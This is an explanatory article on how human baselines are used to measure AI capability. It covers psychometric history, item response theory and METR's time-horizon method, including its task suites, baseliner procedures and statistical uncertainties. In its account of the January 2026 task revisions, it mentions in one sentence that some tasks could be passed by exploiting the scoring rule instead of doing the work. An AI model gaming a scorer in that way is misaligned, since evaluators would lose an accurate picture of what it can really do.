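# Human experts as the measure of AI capability: baselines, completion times and a common scale of skill

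## What does it mean to measure AI against people?

Researchers measure what AI systems can do mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking each answer. The result is usually a percentage. To interpret it, researchers compare it with a human baseline, which is a record of how well people do on the same tasks under stated conditions. This method draws heavily on psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds and analyses tests of human ability, and some of the method's difficulties are more than a century old.

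A score of 60% on a test means little without knowing how well people would do on it. The score is poor if most adults would get everything right, but remarkable if specialists with a week to spend would get 20%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem and proposes expressing the capability of AI systems in terms of human work. Most of the team were at METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own.

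### The main human anchors

The simplest human baseline is the share of tasks that a named group of people solves. The people whose work Kwa and colleagues recorded included professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks that take one to thirty seconds, and in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at tasks that take from a minute to many hours. An AI system that solved 60% of the short tasks would therefore be well behind these people, while one that solved 60% of the long tasks would be somewhat ahead. These comparisons are rough, because some tasks can draw more attempts than others, so the share of attempts that succeed is not quite the share of tasks solved. They also depend on which people were measured, since first-year students would have had different success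 rates.

A second kind of anchor is the time people need. In the same collection of tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about 3 seconds. Writing a Python script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster takes 8 hours. A system that can write the data script but fails at the speed-up falls roughly between 56 minutes and 8 hours on a scale of human working time, however quickly the system itself runs. METR's time horizon turns this idea into a single number, the task length at which a system's predicted chance of success is 50%. Human time can put short and long tasks on one scale, which percentage scores on a benchmark can't do. Tests that are hard enough for a recent model are useless for an old one, and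 the reverse, so no single benchmark can compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7.

Rank within a population is the anchor most familiar from school. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, of the University of Chicago, recommended it in the 1920s for reporting intelligence test results. In his example, from *The Mental Age Concept*, an eight-year-old stands at the 70th percentile of eight-year-olds, which means that 70% of them do worse. The same child might stand at the 50th percentile of ten-year-olds, since only the comparison group has changed. Likewise, if an AI system would have placed in the top tenth of a contest, how impressive that is depends on who entered.

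The last anchor is a judge's comparison of a system's work with an expert's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses this method on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation then compared that product with a model's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested at the time, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons on the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly.

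That figure counts ties in the model's favour, so the professional's work won outright in the remaining 52.4%. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and they weighed style and layout along with correctness. Patwardhan and colleagues found Claude strong on appearance and GPT-5 strong on accuracy. They also concede that experts may have recognised some models by their style. Still, comparison is useful where no answer key exists, and unlike a test with a set number of questions, it has no fixed ceiling, because evaluators can always choose a stronger opponent. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* had long before proposed a way to build a scale from such judgements, for instance about the quality of schoolwork.

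### Ability, difficulty and a curve between them

A percentage treats all tasks alike. Two people with six right answers out of ten get the same mark even if one of them solved the six hardest. It also stays tied to one test, so that 60% here and 40% there admit no comparison. Item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models behind many modern examinations, deals with both problems by giving a number to each test-taker and a number to each item, an item being one task or question. The test-taker's number is ability and the item's is difficulty. The difference between them predicts the chance of success:

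P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When a = 1, the chance is 50% if ability equals difficulty. It rises to 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, if ability is one unit above difficulty, to 88% at two units and to 95% at three. Each further unit adds fewer percentage points (23, then 15, then 7) because the curve flattens as it nears 100%. A one-unit advantage gives 88% on an item with a = 2 but only 62% on one with a = 0.5, as one might expect of a question where luck or an obscure piece of knowledge matters a good deal.

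We can now use the score of 60% to predict a score on another test. Suppose that all the items on the first test have the same difficulty and a = 1. Someone who gets 60% must then have an ability about 0.4 units above that difficulty. If the items on a second test are two units harder, the model predicts that someone with the same ability will get about 17%.

Analysts can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so they estimate both from a table of who succeeded on which items, choosing the values that make those results most probable. Not everyone has to take every item. If two groups sat different tests with some items in common, or if some people sat both, the overlap lets analysts put all the results on one scale, which psychometricians call linking. This is very useful for AI because models from different years have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities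 Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, rates models with a formula of this type, and METR's time horizon uses nearly the same curve, with the logarithm of human completion time in place of difficulty.

The formula does not determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so the analyst chooses both. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by 5 and dividing every *a* by 5 also leaves the predictions unchanged. There is a separate literature on what kind of scale this produces.

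### Order, intervals and ratios

The standard vocabulary for measurement comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, and had ended up disagreeing about what measurement was. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing their meaning.

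The numbers on an ordinal scale can be changed in any way that keeps their order. Placings in a race, for example, could be numbered 1, 5 and 90 instead of 1, 2 and 3, because they record only who finished before whom. The runner in second place may have finished just behind the winner, and the runner in third half a lap behind.

An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal units and an arbitrary zero. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is half the step from 20 to 40. This is still true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 104 and the gaps are 18 and 36. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, because 68 is not twice 50.

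A ratio scale has a true zero as well. Running times belong here. Twenty seconds is double ten seconds, and it remains double in minutes or hours. (Whether a runner who needs half the time has twice the ability is another matter, and the stopwatch cannot settle it.)

An ordinal scale is enough to say that one system is better than another, because the claim stays true under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. Saying that A leads B by twice the gap between B and C requires an interval scale, because such a rescaling can change the relative sizes of the gaps. For example, if A, B and C score 4, 2 and 1, A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C. Squaring the scores gives 16, 4 and 1, which keeps the order but makes A's lead over B four times B's lead over C.

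The distinction affects even ordinary statistics. Stevens pointed out that the person in the middle of a ranking stays there however the scale is stretched, so the median is valid for ordinal data, while an average requires equal units. He did not want to forbid psychologists from averaging their test scores, since the practice had often led to useful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions. He thought intelligence tests gave ordinal scales that were meant to approximate interval ones.

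### Mental age and the search for a unit

Intelligence testing had by then been through most of this argument. Alfred Binet, a French psychologist, wanted to identify schoolchildren who were behind in their development without relying on the word of parents. *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) sets out his scale, a series of short tests of rising difficulty. In one of the easiest, the child has to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and in a slightly harder one, tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood by sight. Binet wrote that intellectual qualities cannot be laid over one another as surfaces can, so the scale gives only "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which serves as a measure for practical purposes.

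In *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children*, Binet and his collaborator Théodore Simon compared each child with what normal children pass at a given age. In an example from an early commentary, *The Binet-Simon Measuring Scale for Intelligence*, a seven-year-old who passes only the tests for age five and below is two years behind. The child's mental age is the age at which most others pass the same items. This measure is appealing in much the same way as a "one-hour task" is today, because people have a feeling for what a five-year-old can do.

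Thurstone thought the idea of mental age was a failure. He showed that it has two definitions that do not agree. The first defines a mental age of eight as the average score of eight-year-olds. The second takes all the children with that score and averages their ages, which generally does not give eight, because age and score are only loosely related. The concept works even less well for adults. If average scores on the available tests stop rising at 16, forty-year-olds do no better on average than sixteen-year-olds, so a mental age of 40 is the same as a mental age of 16.

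He had already worked out a replacement. Thurstone, in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, took results from 3,000 London schoolchildren and made one main assumption, that ability within each age group follows the normal, bell-shaped curve. Question 40 in that set was answered correctly by 39.1% of the seven-year-olds and 68.2% of the eight-year-olds. On a normal curve this puts the question 0.28 standard deviations above the average seven-year-old and 0.47 below the average eight-year-old. But it is one question and must have one place on the line, so

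M₁ + X₁σ₁ = M₂ + X₂σ₂

where M is the average ability of an age group, σ its spread, and X the distance of the question from that average, counted in spreads. With many shared questions one can solve for the averages and spreads of all the ages in turn. Thurstone put the zero at the average of the youngest group, aged about three and a half, and took that group's spread as his unit. Question 40 then falls at 4.43 by the seven-year-olds' results and at 4.17 by the eight-year-olds', and he used the midpoint, 4.3.

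Because Thurstone placed children and questions on one scale, he could make claims about distances, which a ranking cannot support. He reported that test intelligence grows nearly as fast at 14 as at 9, and that the spread among 14-year-olds is nearly twice that among three-year-olds. He wrote in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales* that the one requirement of a unit is constancy, and he rejected a popular rival because its size changed from age to age. His own unit, however, assumes that ability is normally distributed within each age group. The pass rates would fit equally well on a scale stretched at one end, where the age groups would no longer be normally distributed. Whether any such unit is more than a convention remains in dispute.

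### Three questions to keep apart

A comparison between AI and people can go wrong in three places, and success in one is no help in the others.

*Is the human measurement sound?* The answer depends on how many people took part, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and how long they had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, therefore asks developers to report all four for a human baseline. If the baseline is careless, any comparison based on it is unreliable, even if the statistics are good.

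*Is there one axis?* The IRT formula gives each test-taker a single ability, and so assumes that people and systems differ mainly in their position on one axis. Binet had doubts about this, because some children whom his tests placed very low had an excellent musical memory or a gift for mechanical work. He warned that a fifteen-year-old at the level of a three-year-old is not simply like a three-year-old. An AI system at the level of a group of experts may differ from those experts even more.

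Even careful baselines and a clear order from novice to expert to machine may not show whether the step from novice to expert is larger than the step from expert to machine. The order is enough to decide which of two systems to use, but not to say that progress has sped up, because that claim compares the size of this year's gain with last year's.

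## How are human baselines collected?

Most of the human working times behind METR's time horizon come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of computer tasks that David Rein and colleagues published in 2025. It covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The full collection has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. These counts come from *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how long a task AI models can manage without writing out their reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of the 189 tasks.

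### From recruitment to a recorded time

One task, which takes people about nine minutes, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Like the others, it consists of written instructions, some starter files and a program that scores the result from 0 to 1.

To time such a task, METR needs baseliners, its name for people who attempt tasks to provide a human baseline. For HCAST it hires outside contractors who work in one of the relevant fields. Most attended universities ranked among the top 100 in the world, and those who do software tasks have more experience than those who do machine learning or security tasks. METR tries to give people tasks that suit their background, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that it always succeeds.

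Baseliners worked on Vivaria, the platform METR was also using to test AI agents, which are models with tools for acting on a computer. People generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The platform can affect the results. When METR moved its AI tests to Inspect, a platform from the UK AI Security Institute, in January 2026, it compared five models on both platforms and found that two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on Vivaria. The changes in their time horizons were small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates.

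Vivaria records the baseliner's screen and voice during the attempt, and reviewers check the recordings for cheating. METR discards attempts in which someone used a forbidden AI tool. It pays a bonus for success and another for finishing faster than other baseliners, to encourage people to persist and work quickly. But these bonuses can also make it profitable to guess quickly, or to abandon a hard task for one that is more likely to pay. Kwa and colleagues think this caused some of the failures.

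Many tasks are scored as right or wrong. For the rest, METR sets a target score that the baseliner, and later the AI agent, has to reach, so success means the same thing for both.

METR then combines the completion times of the people who succeeded into one task length (excluding failed attempts has its own consequences). It uses the geometric mean, which for two times is the square root of their product. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts affect it less and because it better predicts which tasks AI models will fail. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that the ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer.

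Kwa and colleagues report 286 successful HCAST attempts out of roughly 460, or 62%. They calculate their 51% success rate for the longer tasks by dividing the same 286 successes by the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench combined, so the success rate of METR's baseliners is less certain than it appears from either figure. About 75 HCAST tasks have a measured time, which gives an average of at most four successful attempts per task.

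The numbers are this small because human attempts take a lot of time and money. The study used over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. About 250 of these were on tasks that take seconds, so the other 558 must have averaged around four and a half hours each. Elsewhere in the paper, Kwa and colleagues value an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, based on salaries at Google. At that rate, the attempts would have cost about $363,000 before bonuses, although METR may have paid its contractors quite differently.

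### What people do with the time

Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings to see how the baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Short task lengths are hard to interpret when the recorded time includes reading the instructions. Suppose a ten-minute task includes five minutes of reading instructions. A task with the same instructions but twice as much work would take 15 minutes, only 50% longer. On a task of several hours, five minutes of reading hardly matters.

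The baseliners also spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding, which redirects network traffic from one address to another. METR had designed the tasks to need little background knowledge. In explaining why AI agents usually finish faster than people, METR notes that agents have to look up fewer things. So part of a measured human hour goes to refreshing their memory, which takes an agent very little time. That part probably varies from task to task, and fifty recordings are too few to correct for it.

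### A fixed deadline and a stopwatch

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, consists of seven open-ended machine learning research tasks. In one, people get a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) and have to make the script run as fast as they can without changing what it does. The baseliners came from the same pool as for HCAST, but they had eight hours and were told to get the best score possible.

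RE-Bench provides no completion times because everyone stops at about the same time. Kwa and colleagues instead assign eight hours to each RE-Bench task and count an agent as successful if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for between seven and nine hours. This threshold depends on the deadline, and some of those people must have scored below it, unless they all scored the same. On HCAST, everyone whose time counts reached the target. An "eight-hour task" on HCAST is therefore one that successful people took eight hours to finish, while on RE-Bench the term refers to the average score people reached after about eight hours.

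RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, which HCAST baseliners could not. Kwa and colleagues say access to these tools may have raised the human scores, in which case the agents were compared against a higher standard.

By late 2026 METR was using a fixed deadline to study people who work with AI. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 as an assistant. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. The experiment compares the two models as assistants but provides no baseline for people working without AI. The study is an early research note and had less review than METR's full reports.

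The third collection, SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), required a different procedure because its 66 tasks take at most half a minute. A typical one asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Starting and submitting a task on METR's usual platform adds seconds to tens of seconds, which is too much when the task itself takes two seconds. METR therefore built a separate web application and timed its own employees from after they had read the general instructions until they chose an answer. Three or four people did each task, with only one try at multiple-choice tasks so that they couldn't keep guessing until they got it right.

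Kwa and colleagues originally wrote 71 SWAA tasks, before running any AI model on them, and then dropped those that more than one baseliner failed. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguous questions, but it partly explains the 95% success rate on the remaining tasks. That rate therefore doesn't measure how reliable skilled people are at short tasks in general.

The three procedures are combined into one scale. The shortest times come from METR employees and include almost no reading time. Above one minute, the times come from contractors who start from the instructions. Kwa and colleagues fixed the length of some eight-hour tasks in advance.

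### The missing times for long tasks

Kwa and colleagues count 169 tasks in their discussion of baselines, and 148 of these have human baselines. For the other 21, all from HCAST, they used similar tasks with measured times, and trial runs that had not followed the strict rules, to estimate how long a person would take. At least one person had completed each task.

The gaps became more serious as METR added harder tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks, changing the human time for 26 of them. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and others were easy to pass by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the work. The number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six (43%) to five (16%).

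Kwa and colleagues made a small check of the accuracy of time estimates on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from open-source software. Annotators had sorted these problems by how long they thought a fix would take. METR's baseliners attempted four problems marked as under 15 minutes, and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two problems marked as one to four hours took between two and three hours.

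The annotators may have been less wrong about the short problems than this suggests, because they had in mind an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the software, whereas the baseliners were new to it. Getting oriented would lengthen a short job by a much larger proportion than a long one, which is mildly encouraging for estimates of long tasks. But two problems of two to three hours are weak evidence about tasks of eight hours or more.

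The paper's main author argues in METR's note that imprecise times have little effect on the overall trend. The task lengths range over a factor of about 10,000, and adding random errors to them barely changed the results. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by reanalyzing the data. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the error margins on the models' time horizons by 14%, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

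Systematic errors are more worrying. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, they could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks. A task that would take an ordinary baseliner 16 hours might then be recorded as taking ten, while the times for easy tasks would be unaffected. This could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data from METR.

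Both concerns matter more now because recent models have reached the part of the scale with the fewest measurements. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Longer baselines are hard to obtain even for an organisation that can pay for them. The same progress report describes a study of how much AI speeds up software developers, in which some developers refused to take part, or left out some of their work, because they expected AI to make it faster. Many also used agents on several tasks at once, which made it unclear how long each task took. Some people asked to spend a week on a hard task without AI would probably refuse for the same reason.

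One alternative is to ask people about work they have already done. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR did this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, though METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Still, the interviews revealed that most of the time had gone into ideas that did not work, which METR would have missed by timing only the successful improvements.

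In November 2026 METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tests public models on work relevant to AI research. The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. It also includes more open-ended work. In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged the tests and found none of them useful. This sort of marking needs experts but no human completion time, so it avoids the shortage of long baselines, though it can't put the task on a scale of human hours.

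### When two groups of experts disagree

Many benchmarks ignore time and record only how many questions people get right. Even these scores can vary widely between groups of people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has collected human scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the question's field got 81.2%, while a second group of PhD-level experts, recruited by OpenAI, got 69.7%. Highly skilled people with the same level of education in other fields got 21.9%, even though they were offered a reward for doing well. Blind guessing would get about 25%, since each question has four options.

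A model that scored 75% would have beaten one group of experts and lost to the other. The best models had reached about 94% by June 2026, according to labindex, a website that tracks benchmark results, so they now score above both groups. The date when models overtook the experts still depends on which group is used as the baseline.

The way the questions were chosen may be part of the explanation. GPQA Diamond is a subset of a larger collection, on which labindex reports scores of 65% for experts and 34% for people from other fields. On the subset, the experts score much higher and the outsiders much lower. The selection must therefore have favoured questions that experts got right and outsiders got wrong. This is a reasonable way to find sound questions that require expertise, but it makes the scores of those particular people a poor guide to how others would do.

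A score slightly below chance, such as 21.9%, can result from how the questions were selected, so it is not a sign that skilled outsiders do worse than random guessing. Suppose that three people guess at random on a long four-option test and each get 25%. If the designers keep only the questions that at most one of the three got right, their same answers now score about 17%. A new person who guessed on the remaining questions would still get 25%.

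The same effect can raise the experts' score. If the first group's answers helped decide which questions stayed, their 81.2% is partly luck, because the selection favored questions they had happened to get right. OpenAI's experts were a separate group, so they would not have had this advantage. Their 69.7% is closer to what the first group scored on the full collection. The two groups may also have differed in ability, pay or effort, and the scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

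The same group can have more than one score. The experts scored 65% on the full collection, or 74% if one disregards clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The higher score gives a better idea of what experts know, but careless mistakes should count when measuring how often experts answer correctly in practice.

Recruitment differs still more between benchmarks. In the Policy Lab's collection, the 40% for "skilled generalists" on MATH, a set of competition problems, comes from one computer science PhD student, and the 90% for "top performers" comes from one three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The expert score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. For FrontierMath, 40 strong mathematics students and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. The recorded 35% includes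 every problem that at least one team solved, so it may be higher than any single team's score.

### What a baseline report should contain

In a 2025 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Wei and colleagues argue that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI. They offer a checklist for collecting and reporting baselines. The Policy Lab endorses the checklist after finding that its own human scores came from studies with very different sample sizes, incentives, time limits and tools.

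*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to describe the participants, the resources they could use and how the human test differed from the AI test. If a developer summarises the human results differently from the model's, it should explain why. This would apply, for example, if it compared the best of several people with a model's average. A developer without a human baseline should say why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and describe how it obtained any expert judgement it uses instead.

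Kwa and colleagues would meet these requirements fairly well. They describe the baseliners, the payment scheme and the different rules for AI tools, and state how many tasks have no measured time. The single FrontierMath figure of 35% would need a lot of explanation, because it pools the answers of several teams and so isn't directly comparable to the score of a model working alone.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading AI models from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three developers gave some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details were missing from all three reports.

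## How does human completion time become a scale of AI capability?

METR times people on each task to measure the task's length. To place an AI model on the same scale, METR has the model attempt every task and looks for the length at which it is as likely to fail as to succeed.

METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that a team couldn't simply split up and do in parallel. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems therefore counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. Debugging a complex system for a day does count as a long task when each repair uncovers another problem.

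### From successes and failures to a time horizon

In the original study by Kwa and colleagues, each model tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. (By May 2026 METR was using six attempts.) They then assumed that the chance of success depends on the task's length, t, in this way:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and h and b are estimated separately for each model. When t equals h, the difference in the inner brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. The slope, b, sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithms, the horizon and the task's length affect the chance of success only through their ratio.

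A model with a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.8 would have a 75% chance of completing a 30-minute task. The task is a quarter of the horizon, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.11, and 1/(1 + exp(−1.11)) is 75%. On an eight-hour task, four times the horizon, the model's chance of success would be 25%.

The same formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p, as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b). For 80% this is 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.8), or about 21 minutes. Someone who needs this model to succeed four times out of five would therefore need to limit it to tasks of about 20 minutes, even though its 50% horizon is two hours. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps in real models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

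METR estimates h and b by choosing the values that make the model's record of successes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so that a large family of near-duplicates can't dominate the result. A family of four tasks therefore counts twice as much as a single unrelated task, not four times as much. To calculate the margin of error, METR repeats the fit thousands of times on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts, and reports the range that covers 95% of the results.

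A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average across tasks, and the rate on any one task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks the model can do, and rerunning it on a task it has failed will often not help.

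### How the method differs from item response theory

The formula has the same shape as the IRT curve, with ln h as the model's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. In ordinary IRT, analysts estimate difficulty from the test-takers' results, while METR fixes it in advance from human completion time. If nearly every model solved a task that took people four hours, an IRT analysis would give the task a low difficulty, whereas METR's method would leave it at four hours and raise the models' horizons.

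The human times don't depend on how the models perform, so model results can't correct mistakes in them, and those mistakes can distort the horizon. But this independence lets researchers test whether human time predicts which tasks models fail. The horizon is also in hours, a unit anyone can understand.

The slope also differs in that IRT assigns it to the item, so a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. METR gives each model its own slope, so two models' curves can cross and their ranking can depend on the success rate chosen. The model in the example above has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 21 minutes. A second model with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 1.5 has a longer 80% horizon, about 36 minutes.

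The data may not justify giving each model its own slope. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR compared several curves by how well they predicted a model's results on task families left out of the fit. A version with one slope for all models did best. With a common slope the curves never cross, and every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon.

The critique *How to game the METR plot* raises a more basic doubt about whether the horizon adds much to an ordinary percentage score. It gets nearly the same trend as METR using only each model's overall success rate, the task lengths and an assumed slope of 0.7, without considering which tasks each model solved.

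Suppose that a set of tasks takes humans between one minute and 16 hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that a model solves every task up to a certain length, its horizon, and none beyond it. A model that solves 70% of the tasks then has a horizon of about two hours, and one that solves 80% has a horizon of about four, so ten more percentage points roughly double the horizon. Human completion times let us convert scores into hours in this way, but the conversion is meaningful only if tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI models.

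### Are slow tasks hard for AI models?

Kwa and colleagues averaged all their models' success rates on each task and compared the averages with the logarithm of human completion time. Human time accounted for about 83% of the variance in average success, which fell by about seven percentage points with each doubling of human time. The models also tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between models.

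Much of the strong fit comes from including very short tasks. One reader in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* repeated the calculation without the SWAA tasks, which take people at most half a minute. R² fell to about 0.51, but the slope hardly changed. One of METR's researchers answered that R² always falls when the range of lengths gets narrower. If every task took 47 minutes, human time could explain none of the differences between them, even if it were a good measure of difficulty.

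That is a fair defence of the statistic, but recent models solve nearly all the half-minute tasks. They differ in their performance on longer tasks, where human time explains only about half of the variation in average success.

Difficulty for AI models doesn't rise uniformly with human completion time, even across the longer tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that it does over most of the range, but that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

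Reading time may be part of the reason, because baseliners often spent a large share of their time on short tasks reading the instructions. If that share varies between tasks, a recorded time of ten minutes is a poor guide to how much work the task involved.

A task that takes a person longer can be easier for a machine, as a pocket calculator shows in another example from the discussion of the critique. For a person multiplying on paper, the work grows with the number of digits in one number times the number of digits in the other. A calculator fails only when the result is too long for its display. With a ten-digit display, it can multiply two five-digit numbers, which takes a person 25 small multiplications, but not an eleven-digit number by a one-digit number, which takes a person only 11.

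AI models show less extreme versions of this. Writing for METR, a main contributor to the time-horizon paper reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, and attributes the gap to weaknesses like poor perception. Within computer use, success may still decline as tasks take humans longer, but a two-hour horizon in software would correspond to a horizon of only one to three minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

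The author also describes a case where the relationship seems to disappear: SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, even though price should be a reasonable proxy for an engineer's hours. The author doesn't know why. Prices also depend on the client's budget and urgency, so this is weaker evidence against using human time as a scale than a missing correlation with measured hours would be.

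Even among METR's own tasks, length does not fully determine how hard a task is for a model. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

### Current values and why they are uncertain

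The original study estimated a time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. Horizons doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of the same models on a larger set of tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

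Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about values above 16 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues report in METR's November update that capabilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

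Time horizons above 16 hours are hard to measure because models fail too few of the tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to place the model between them. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and none of the tasks takes people more than 30 hours. There is therefore plenty of evidence that its time horizon is longer than a few hours, but little evidence of an upper limit.

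The fitted curve fills that gap partly with evidence from very easy tasks, which models occasionally fail. The curve would normally give a strong model a success rate of, say, 99.9% on these tasks, so even a few failures make the fit much worse, and a flatter curve fits better. A flatter curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks.

METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

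A mistake in METR's own analysis had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%.

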